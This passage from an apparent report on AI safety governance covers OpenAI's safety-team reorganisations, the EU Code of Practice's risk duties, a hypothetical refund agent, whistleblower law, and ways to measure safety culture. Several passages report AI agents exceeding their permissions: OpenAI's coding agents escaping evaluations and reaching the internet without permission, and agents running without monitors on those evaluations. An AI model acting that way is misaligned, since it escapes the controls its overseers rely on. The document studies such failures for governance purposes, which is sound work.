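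Everyone can have a duty to report a problem, but one named person has to decide what to do about it, and that person needs enough power to enforce the decision.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has repeatedly and publicly moved its safety staff since 2024. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) describes most of these moves. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* and Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* add details.

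| Date | Change | What happened to the people or the work |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves Superalignment | Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left |
| October 2024 | The AGI Readiness team ends | Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Spring 2025 | The head of Preparedness steps down | OpenAI puts all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group |
| February 2026 | News emerges that OpenAI has disbanded Mission Alignment | Seven staff move to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, becomes "chief futurist" |
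| July 2026 | Safety teams merge into research | They report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness changes, in a way that OpenAI disputes | Senior staff in existing teams take on separate risks |

The list overstates the loss a little because these teams did different jobs. Superalignment worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Mission Alignment promoted the company's stated mission, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should benefit everyone, so closing it did not remove a check on any model. Preparedness, created in 2023, assessed whether models could help cause catastrophes.

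Some of the decline came from resignations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. His figures are one former employee's estimate and depend on whose work counts as AGI safety.

OpenAI strengthened board oversight in the same period. The Decoder reported that in September 2024 the company made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of directors, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with the power to delay a release. The committee can consider only what others bring to it, which OpenAI says includes regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release.

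#### The merger with research

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff he planned to leave after a reorganisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the new structure in a memo seen by WIRED. He wrote that demands on safety were growing because OpenAI was training models much faster and had far less time between releases. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

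Chen's reason is a good argument for embedded specialists. A safety team that only reviews work at the end of a short release cycle will mostly approve it. TNW reports that critics say a team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Staff who join a training project early can change more of it, but may find it harder to object when their manager is also responsible for finishing the model. The merger was OpenAI's second of this kind in under two years.

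#### The dispute over Preparedness

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI told TNW that it had not, and that it had leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Neither the newspaper nor OpenAI disputes that responsibility for these subjects is now split among senior staff in existing teams. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves.

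The dispute is partly about wording. OpenAI says one person, Jain, still looks at all the catastrophic risks together, but Jain also runs the rest of safety and reports to an executive who has to deliver research. Greg Brockman, the company's president, defended the change as "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of products. TNW itself makes a fair argument for the company, which is that people tend to file warnings with a central team instead of acting on them.

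#### What has happened since

OpenAI has still slowed down under the new structure. In September 2026 it gave Astra, a model in development, a "Critical" rating for cyber capability, the first model to get one. It had delayed parts of the model's development and launch while it strengthened the protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. This is evidence for OpenAI's side, but it would be stronger if the company had said who made each decision and whether anyone had argued against it.

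Several safety staff disagreed. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to, CNA reports in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*.

In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had been closely involved in investigating the Hugging Face incident. Korbak had been the main technical contact with METR, the outside testing organisation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the researchers' safety concerns played any part. Korbak wrote that the company objected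 to how he communicated with METR, which was his job, but that it didn't say what he had done wrong. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but whatever the reason for the firings, other staff who work with outside testers may now be more careful about what they say.

Later that month, Aleksander Madry returned to OpenAI, which he had left in May 2026. He had led Preparedness there until mid-2024. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that he will work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on how the pace of progress should affect the company's strategy. This again places someone with safety experience alongside the chief scientist instead of in a separate unit.

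California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

#### Assessors from outside

OpenAI has also begun to embed people it doesn't employ. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic in promising independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can access unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and talk to researchers.

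The terms give assessors less access than promised. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors cannot read Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only some can talk to employees at all. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the field has no standards yet for such work, and that the company expects to deepen the arrangement.

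*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, gives more of the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce has only six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the main purpose of such an evaluator.

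Unlike ordinary embedded specialists, these assessors don't depend on OpenAI for promotion, but they do depend on it for access and probably for being invited back. The right to report a refusal is valuable because refusals could otherwise go unnoticed. Companies could give their own embedded staff the same right.

### Who makes the final decision

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints answers for the outcome. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on severe risks and recommends whether to launch. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, but only the board itself can reverse it. Employees can ask for a summary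 of the test results and the group's recommendation, so a chief executive who overrules the group can't easily hide it from them.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and informed the board. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer. Kaplan had plenty of authority and knew the models well, but also helped lead the research that the policy was meant to restrain.

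Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Taking a Responsible Path to AGI* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by the chief operating officer and the senior director of responsibility, that reviews research and projects. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses the risks of more general systems and recommends precautions. A chief operating officer is further from the research than a chief scientist, but a council can spread a decision over so many people that no one has to defend it.

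### The division of duties in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to providers of the most advanced models, and the experts who led its drafting assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter's Measure 8.1 separates four duties that companies often mix up.

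- Ownership means managing the risk and the response to serious incidents. It goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They pass parts of it down to the managers of particular products or research areas.
- Support and monitoring means helping with the risk work and checking how it is going, including by carrying out risk assessments. At least one executive has this duty, for example a chief risk officer, and that executive must not also run research or product development.
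- Assurance means telling the board, or another independent body, whether the risk work is adequate. A head of internal audit might do this, with outside auditors where appropriate.
- Oversight means supervising the whole process, and goes to a committee of the board or a similar independent body.

The head of research owns the risk because they set the schedule, the budget and the priorities. A chief risk officer who owned it would be in the same position as the ethics owners, answering for an outcome that other people control. Ownership also means the head of research can't blame the safety team for failing to stop a bad launch. But the head of research has a conflict of interest, since nobody has a stronger reason to play down the risk, so a different executive does the monitoring.

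Smaller companies can use a lighter version. A company that follows all of this division of duties counts as having met Measure 8.1, but it may instead allocate the duties in some other suitable way.

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management to oversee whether the people with these duties have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but a monitor may need it to repeat a suspicious test on a large model. If the research team has booked the machines for training, the monitor has to ask for access from the people whose work is in question. OpenAI promised Superalignment a fifth of its computing power in 2023 and dissolved the team the next year, so a promise of resources means little unless someone checks that they arrive.

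OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, summarises how the company meets the Code. It makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance in the EU, and that subsidiary's board oversees the risk. Otherwise, it refers readers to the decision rules in the *Preparedness Framework*. It doesn't name an executive who owns the risk, or one who monitors it from outside research and product, though the full version that OpenAI gives to regulators may.

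The July merger makes the missing name more important. Under the Code, a vice president of research and safety could own the risk but could not also be the independent monitor, because the job includes research. If OpenAI has given monitoring to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer, the merger fits the Code well enough.

Measure 8.1 doesn't settle who may stop a launch or what happens when the owner and the monitor disagree. A company could fill all four positions and still have a monitor whose reports, however good, don't affect its decisions.

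### One launch at the furniture shop

The Code doesn't cover the furniture shop, which only uses another company's model, but the shop can still use the Code's division of duties. Suppose the refund agent has finished its trial and the head of product wants it to handle all 20,000 weekly conversations from Monday, before the spring sale.

| Duty | Who has it | Power over this launch |
|---|---|---|
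| Ownership | The head of product, with the product manager responsible for daily work | Proposes the launch, and can cancel it at any time |
| Support and monitoring | The finance director, who runs neither product nor engineering | Can stop the launch |
| Assurance | An outside auditor, who checks 100 refunds and 100 refused claims each quarter | Can't stop it, but reports directly to the board's committee |
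| Oversight | A board committee of two directors with no job in the company | Can reverse any decision, and hears complaints that a warning got nowhere |

The finance director isn't a safety expert and has to rely on the champion and the refund clerk for the details. But the shop doesn't need to hire a chief risk officer, and the finance director will notice if the shop loses money. The director may be less likely to notice when the agent wrongly refuses an honest customer, because a refusal looks like a saving, so the auditor also checks refused claims.

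In the trial, the agent gave refunds in 11% of conversations and staff in 6%. The clerk reads 50 of the agent's refunds and finds 20 that it should have refused. At full volume the agent would give 2,200 refunds a week, and about 880 of them would be wrong, costing $39,600 at $45 each. Staff make mistakes too, so the finance director asks the clerk to read 50 of their refunds, and 5 are wrong. At that rate, staff would give about 120 bad refunds a week, costing $5,400. The agent's extra mistakes would therefore cost about $34,000 a week, while it would save perhaps $20,000 in staff time. The samples are small, but the finance director judges the evidence sufficient and stops the launch on Thursday.

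The head of product can appeal to the chief executive, who must answer in writing within two working days. The launch stays stopped in the meantime, because otherwise a slow answer would amount to permission. The appeal has some merit because customers were more satisfied in the trial, and those who get an easy refund may come back and buy a sofa. The chief executive could reasonably let the agent launch with a lower limit on automatic refunds, or accept the loss until the sale ends.

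If the chief executive overrules the finance director, the written reasons go to the board's committee the same day. When the March accounts show the loss, the committee can see who accepted the risk and on what evidence, so nobody has to work out whether to blame the engineers, the clerk or the model.

People lower down also need a way to raise concerns or stop the agent. If the clerk thinks the launch is a mistake and the finance director won't listen, the clerk can write to the chair of the committee without telling a manager first. Once the agent is running, the engineer on call can switch off its refunds without anyone's permission. Only the head of product can switch them back on, and only with the finance director's agreement. Stopping something should be easier than restarting it, or people will hesitate to stop it.

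The chief executive still outranks everyone but the board, whatever the organisation chart looks like. A finance director who stops three launches and loses all three appeals will probably not stop a fourth, so the committee should check how often stops are upheld. If none are, it should find out whether the finance director has poor judgement or the chief executive isn't listening.

### What the White House Accord leaves open

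The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

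The layers resemble the duties in the Code. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording, in which companies are to "empower" the internal team. The four points don't require that team to be independent of research and product, though "empower" suggests real authority. They also don't name an executive responsible for the risk or anyone who may stop a launch. Meta, which has automated much of its risk review, could probably meet the second layer with a small team that audits the software.

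The accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, and it doesn't settle who picks the auditors or what standards they use, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has still had some effect, as OpenAI presented its four outside assessors partly as a way of keeping its commitments under it. But OpenAI also chose those assessors itself and agreed the scope with each of them, which shows how a company will settle questions about auditors and standards if nobody else does.

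### Whistleblower protection in California

Employees may have to go outside a company when every route inside it fails. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects some who do. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing a covered employee for reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who used it monthly updates,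 and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

Under the act, officers and directors have to see the reports, but the whistleblower provisions don't make any of them responsible for stopping the reported activity. The list of protected recipients doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells an evaluator something the company considers confidential can't rely on these provisions, even if the company hired the evaluator to look for that kind of problem. Reports about the refund agent's faults would never qualify, because mistaken refunds don't cause deaths.

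The definition of a covered employee matters most for ordinary engineers, because it includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a central safety team clearly qualifies. An engineer who sets up servers and happens to notice that a sandbox is open may not, although other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct. A company might extend the protection to all its engineers by writing safety duties into their job descriptions, though a court could read the definition more narrowly. Engineers who are told that safety is everyone's job therefore have a practical reason to ask for that duty in writing.

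## Measuring whether integration works

A company can train its engineers, add launch gates and appoint risk owners without learning whether these steps prevent harm. Most figures that companies publish measure activity, such as courses completed and products reviewed, because activity is easy to count.

### Four levels of evidence

Trainers often sort the evidence about a course into four levels, which Donald Kirkpatrick, an American specialist in workplace training, introduced in 1959.

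| Level | Question | Example from AI safety | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did people like the training and find it useful? | Feedback forms after a threat-modelling workshop | An entertaining trainer gets high marks |
| Learning | Do people know more, or can they do more? | A quiz, or finding the open route in a practice sandbox | People who can do the check in class may skip it at work |
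| Behaviour | Do people work differently afterwards? | The share of sandboxes that engineers test from the inside before a run | People may take more care only while someone is counting |
| Results | Does less harm follow? | Break-ins to real systems, or refunds paid by mistake | Harm is often too rare to count, and it has many causes |

Microsoft's best-known figure, that 99% of employees completed a business conduct course, falls below all four levels because it measures participation, not whether employees liked the course or learned anything. Microsoft also offered employees more than 500 AI-related educational resources in 2025, but that figure counts what they could have used. Its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations that year. Those operations are real safety work, but their number doesn't measure how many serious flaws the team found or how many of them engineers fixed.

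A low completion rate is more informative than a high one. If only 15 of the 25 engineers who set up test environments have done the sandbox exercise, the company knows that ten people may be launching tests without that training. If all 25 have done it, the company still has to find out whether they check their sandboxes.

A good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. Most studies of ethics teaching measure only reaction and learning. The phishing trials measured behaviour, and compulsory training barely changed it. For most companies, behaviour is the best level to aim for because it is closer to harm than a quiz score and happens often enough to measure.

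### Why harm is hard to count

Suppose a company has launched 60 AI products since it began training its engineers, and none has caused a serious incident. This sounds like success, but the true risk could still be fairly high. If every launch has the same chance *p* of a serious incident, and the launches are independent, the chance of *n* launches without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

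(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 60 launches the bound is 3/60, or 5%, so the record is compatible with a rate as high as one serious incident in 20 launches.

Suppose the company had two serious incidents in the 60 launches before the training, a rate of 3.3%. If the training changed nothing, the company would still have a 13% chance of getting through the next 60 launches without a serious incident. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 launches in a row without a serious incident, which would take about a century at 30 launches a year.

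The rule also understates the risk when launches share a weakness. All four incidents that Anthropic assessed in 2026 happened in tests built by one partner. Sixty products that use the same payment service may all work until the service slows down, so their record is much weaker evidence than 60 independent successes.

People don't report every incident, either. They may fear blame, dislike the paperwork or never notice that anything went wrong. If a company hears about only half of its serious incidents, zero reports in 60 launches puts the upper bound at about 10% instead of 5%.

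Better reporting can make a safer company look more dangerous. Suppose engineers have 40 near misses in a year and report a quarter of them, or 10. The company then improves its checks and stops blaming people who report. Next year there are 30 near misses and engineers report 60% of them, or 18. Near misses have fallen by a quarter, but reports have risen by 80%, so a director who sees only the reports might cancel the programme.

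Safety is hard to measure across the whole field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that documented AI incidents are increasing, but more harm, wider use of AI and more attention from journalists could each explain part of the rise. According to the report, the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time do not exist.

Rewarding people for good safety figures makes the figures less reliable. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control, an idea now usually simplified to "a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure". If a head of product gets a bonus for having fewer than five safety incidents, the quickest way to earn it is to record the fifth as a "service interruption". Companies should keep incident counts out of bonuses. They can instead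 reward people for reporting and repairing problems, though people can manipulate those figures too.

### Seeded hazard tests at work

A company can measure whether integration works without waiting for rare accidents. Like the lecturer in the traffic-sign assignment, a small group outside the product team can plant known flaws in designs, proposed code changes or copies of test environments. It might remove the refund limit from a code change one week and leave a route to the internet in a practice sandbox the next. The score is the share of planted flaws that someone finds by a set date. The group keeps a list of the flaws and removes any that remain before anything goes live.

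The test can also give a rough estimate of how many real flaws remain. Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted flaws, and also 30 real ones. If real flaws are as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 60% of the real flaws too. That means there were about 50 real flaws, and about 20 remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because a planted flaw is one that somebody has already thought of.

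A group that wants good results can plant obvious flaws, or a member can warn a friend on the team. Engineers may also learn the planters' habits, such as always submitting code changes on the same day from the same account, and look for those instead of the flaws themselves. To prevent this, the group can copy flaws from recent incidents, have different colleagues submit them, and ask someone outside the company to rate their difficulty. It should also tell everyone in advance that some flaws will be planted, since engineers who discover a secret test may trust the next real warning less.

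### Counts from ordinary work

Companies already record much of the data they need for other measures. Microsoft, for example, is building internal tools that bring together risk assessments, adversarial tests, measurement results and incident data. A company could use records like these to see at what stage people find problems and whether they now find them earlier.

Here are a hypothetical company's figures for the year before it introduced threat modelling and the year after.

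| Where people first found the problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling or design | 6 | 20 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 18 |
| Launch gate | 12 | 6 |
| After release | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 50 |

The share of problems found after release fell from 20% to 12%, but much of this improvement comes from 14 extra problems found at the design stage. If those were trivial, such as a missing label on a diagram, they should be excluded, which makes the share about 17%. A team can easily report trivial problems if its manager wants to see early detection. Someone from another team should therefore rate how serious each problem is, and the company should count only the serious ones.

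Another useful measure is the number of launches that a gate delays or changes. If a gate has reviewed 200 products and changed none, the share it changes is likely below about 1.5%, by the rule of three. Either the reviewers approve everything, or teams fix their products beforehand because they expect a strict review. The figures on where people find problems help distinguish these two explanations, since careful teams will have found many problems before the gate.

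Reviewers can inflate the number of changes and delays attributed to safety by demanding petty changes, and a head of product can do so by announcing an unrealistic date and later calling the delay a safety measure. Reviewers should have to name the risk that each change reduces, and someone should check a sample of their answers. There is no correct number of delays, but a company that makes its engineers better at safety should eventually need fewer.

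The time from report to repair is harder to dispute, as long as the company looks beyond the average. Suppose engineers repair 19 of 20 reported flaws within three days, while the last has been open for 140 days because fixing it would require rebuilding the login system. The typical repair time is short, but the last flaw may matter most. Directors should also see how long the oldest serious flaw has been open. Teams can make repair times look shorter by closing a report when they have only planned the repair, or by lowering the flaw's severity rating. The person who reported the flaw should confirm that it is gone, and someone should rerun the test that exposed it.

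The EU Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, but not for fixing the faults that caused them. A company must send its first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within ten days if the model was involved in a death. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A company could therefore meet every deadline while leaving a fault unrepaired for a year.

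A company can tell whether it is learning from incidents by checking whether their causes repeat. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were on the internet again a day after the company restarted its tests, and a good incident record should make that kind of repeat obvious. But a team can hide a repeat by describing the cause differently each time. It might attribute three incidents to "human error", "a configuration issue" and "a communication gap" when all three happened because nobody had tested the connection. A fixed list of causes helps, as long as someone from another team chooses from it. The Code calls for a root-cause analysis of each serious incident, along with any related pattern of near misses.

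### Surveys and Measure 8.3

None of these figures includes problems that people don't report. Anonymous surveys can help show how many people stay silent, and the Code treats such surveys as a sign of a healthy risk culture. Its Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote such a culture and ensure that the people responsible for managing risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to risk.

The measure gives seven examples of what to look for. One is that anonymous surveys find staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the company's safety framework. Another is that staff actively use the internal reporting channels and the company acts properly on their reports. The other five are leaders who explain the framework clearly, room to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk, a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation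 against people who inform the authorities.

The example about reporting channels avoids much of the trouble with counting reports. An unused channel is a bad sign, since 400 engineers are unlikely to go a year without a concern, but a busy one is a good sign only if the company acts on the reports. But the Code offers all seven as examples, so a company doesn't have to run a survey, and the Code sets no minimum score for those that do.

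The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on their safety practices. Its description of best practice includes at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". This is a sensible threshold, but a company could meet it and still have a serious problem.

Suppose 160 of 400 engineers answer and 128 of them agree. That is 80%, comfortably above the threshold. But the real figure could be anywhere from 32%, if the 240 who didn't answer would all have disagreed, to 92%, if they would all have agreed. It is probably below 80%, because people who are afraid may well distrust a survey their employer calls anonymous and not answer it.

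Even if everyone responds, the average can hide the answers of the people who matter most. If 350 of the 375 engineers with ordinary jobs agree, but only 5 of the 25 who set up test environments do, the company still scores 89%. It should report that group's results separately, but not those of a team of four, whose manager could guess who wrote what. The survey also leaves out anyone who has already resigned because speaking up felt unsafe, so the score rises if enough of them leave.

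Managers can influence the answers by sending the survey just after a bonus, or by reminding everyone that a poor score would embarrass the team. It helps to ask about events as well as feelings, because a question such as "Have you raised a safety concern in the past six months, and did anything change?" is harder to answer out of politeness. An outside organisation should hold the individual answers.

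The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, plus xAI for the safety chapter alone. Meta isn't on the list. Measure 8.3 is in the safety chapter, so it applies only to the few signatories with the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, including by requesting information. The Commission could then ask for a company's survey questions and response rate as well as its score.

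### A trial of safety training

Companies can use seeded hazards to test training properly. Suppose reviewers at a large company find 60% of planted hazards, and a new course is meant to raise this to 70%. The company gives the course to some reviewers, chosen at random, and the others take it later. Before they do, the company plants one hazard in each of a series of design reviews and records whether the reviewers find it.

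The company must first decide how sure it wants to be. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when the course does nothing (the 5% level). It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if the course really works that well (80% power). The usual formula for the number of reviews in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.60 and *p*₂ is 0.70. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The squared sum is about 7.84, the part in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45, and the squared difference is 0.01. The result is about 353 reviews in each group, or 706 in all.

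The number of reviews needed depends most on the difference in detection rates between the groups, because the formula squares it. If an automatic check raised detection from 60% to 90%, a study would need about 29 reviews in each group to show the improvement, compared with nearly 1,500 if a course raised detection from 60% to 65%.

#### Why whole teams should take the course together

The company should assign whole teams to the course or the waiting list, even though choosing individual engineers at random would be simplest. Engineers review designs together, so if half a team takes the course, they will tell the others what to look for, and the untrained half will improve too. The comparison would then make the course look less useful than it is.

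This needs a larger sample because reviews by one team resemble each other. The team has the same leader, the same checklist and perhaps the same colleague who always thinks of payments. Ten reviews from one team therefore give less information than one review from each of ten teams. To allow for this, the company multiplies the sample by:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

In this formula, *m* is the number of reviews per team, and *ρ* (rho) is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between teams. If each team does 10 reviews and *ρ* is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The company then needs about 671 reviews in each group, or 68 teams per group and 136 in all. The 0.1 is a guess, and a small pilot would give a better estimate.

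More reviews per team help only to a point. With 20 reviews each, the company still needs 52 teams per group. Even with unlimited reviews, it would need 36, because reviewing the same teams more often doesn't show how other teams would have done.

A company with 400 engineers in teams of eight has only 50 teams, so it can't run this trial. A smaller trial with 25 teams in each group and 10 reviews per team has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to about 76%, but it could easily miss a rise to 70%. The company can improve its chances by testing every team before the course and comparing how much each one changes, which removes some of the difference between good and bad teams from the results.

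This is a lot of work even for a company with enough teams. If planting and removing each hazard takes half an hour, 1,360 reviews would take 680 hours. That effort is reasonable before committing thousands of hours a year to a compulsory course, but not before running an inexpensive half-hour workshop that nobody objects to.

#### What a small company can do

A company with eight teams can pick four at random, train them, and then test all eight on the same set of planted hazards. The other four teams take the course after the test. There are 70 ways to choose four teams from eight, so if the course has no effect and no teams tie, the trained teams have only a 1 in 70 chance of taking the top four places. If they do take them, that is good evidence that the course works. A weaker result wouldn't show that the course fails, since only a large effect is likely to put all four trained teams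 on top.

The furniture shop has a single team of eight engineers and no other team to compare it with. It could plant one hazard a month, but if the team finds 7 of 12 in the first year and 9 of 12 in the second, the improvement could easily be luck. The shop will learn more by asking why the engineers missed each hazard. If they overlook a missing refund limit because the review page shows only changed lines, the shop can fix the page that afternoon. Several small companies could also share hazards and pool their results in one trial.

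### What outsiders can see

Customers, regulators and job applicants rely on outside assessments because they can't plant hazards in a company. The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index is among the most detailed. Seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

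The index tracks published promises well. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to agreed danger limits. It also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a launch independently of its executives. Anyone can check such findings against the companies' documents, and companies may hesitate to weaken a promise if someone compares the old and new versions twice a year.

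The institute also learned some facts about internal practice from a questionnaire it sent the companies. OpenAI said that outside safety tests of its model finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Google DeepMind acknowledged very minor changes, not mentioned in the summary in its model card, between the version of Gemini 3.1 Pro it tested and the one it released. But only five of the nine companies replied, and the institute cannot check their answers.

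A true answer can also fail to reveal a problem. OpenAI told the institute that its monitoring system covered all its standard internal coding agents. It later explained that it had not run such monitors on the evaluations from which its agents escaped. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, a few days after an OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission, and OpenAI then ranked first for risk assessment in the index. The experts could not have known about the gap in monitoring, because nobody outside the company did.

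The index's marks for whistleblowing show how far policy and practice can differ. The institute gave each company's policy a score from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points. Only Meta scored above 0 for training staff and investigators, and it got the full 10. But Meta has obtained a ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a critical memoir, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The institute concluded that such conduct undermines a reasonable policy. An employee deciding whether to report a problem will probably pay more attention to that case than to the training.

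All nine companies scored 0 for measuring whether their whistleblowing systems work, for example by tracking retaliation and how satisfied whistleblowers are. The institute also gave 0 when it had no information, which may be a fair penalty for secrecy, but it means that some companies may measure this and keep the results private. Mistral, which came last and didn't answer the questionnaire, objected that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Some of the objection may be fair, because Mistral lets users download and modify its models, but a company can do that and still publish a whistleblower policy.

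Silence is similarly hard to interpret when the institute judges whether staff feel free to speak. It counts few public leaks as a good sign because it takes them to mean that the company is dealing with problems internally, but frightened staff also leak very little. The institute found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that all is well or that nobody dares to talk.

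The index is weakest on the work of ordinary engineers. Companies use the questionnaire to describe the teams that focus mainly on technical safety research and to report how many staff they have. A company that had taught its product engineers to do more of the safety work might have fewer specialists to list, and could look worse as a result. The institute warns that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture.

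The institute could easily add some better questions, such as what share of planted hazards engineers found last year, how old the oldest serious flaw is, and how many launches changed because of a review. Companies would still choose what to disclose and might plant easy hazards. An assessor working inside a company could avoid this by planting an open internet connection in a copy of a test environment and timing how long the engineers take to find it.

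## How software security, aviation, surgery and chemical engineering did it

Older fields have had longer to learn what compulsory safety work achieves. Microsoft, the airlines, hospitals and chemical engineering departments all made safety part of ordinary practitioners' work, usually after deaths or security breaches. The results vary widely, and some of the best-known successes look weaker after a few years.

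### Software security at Microsoft

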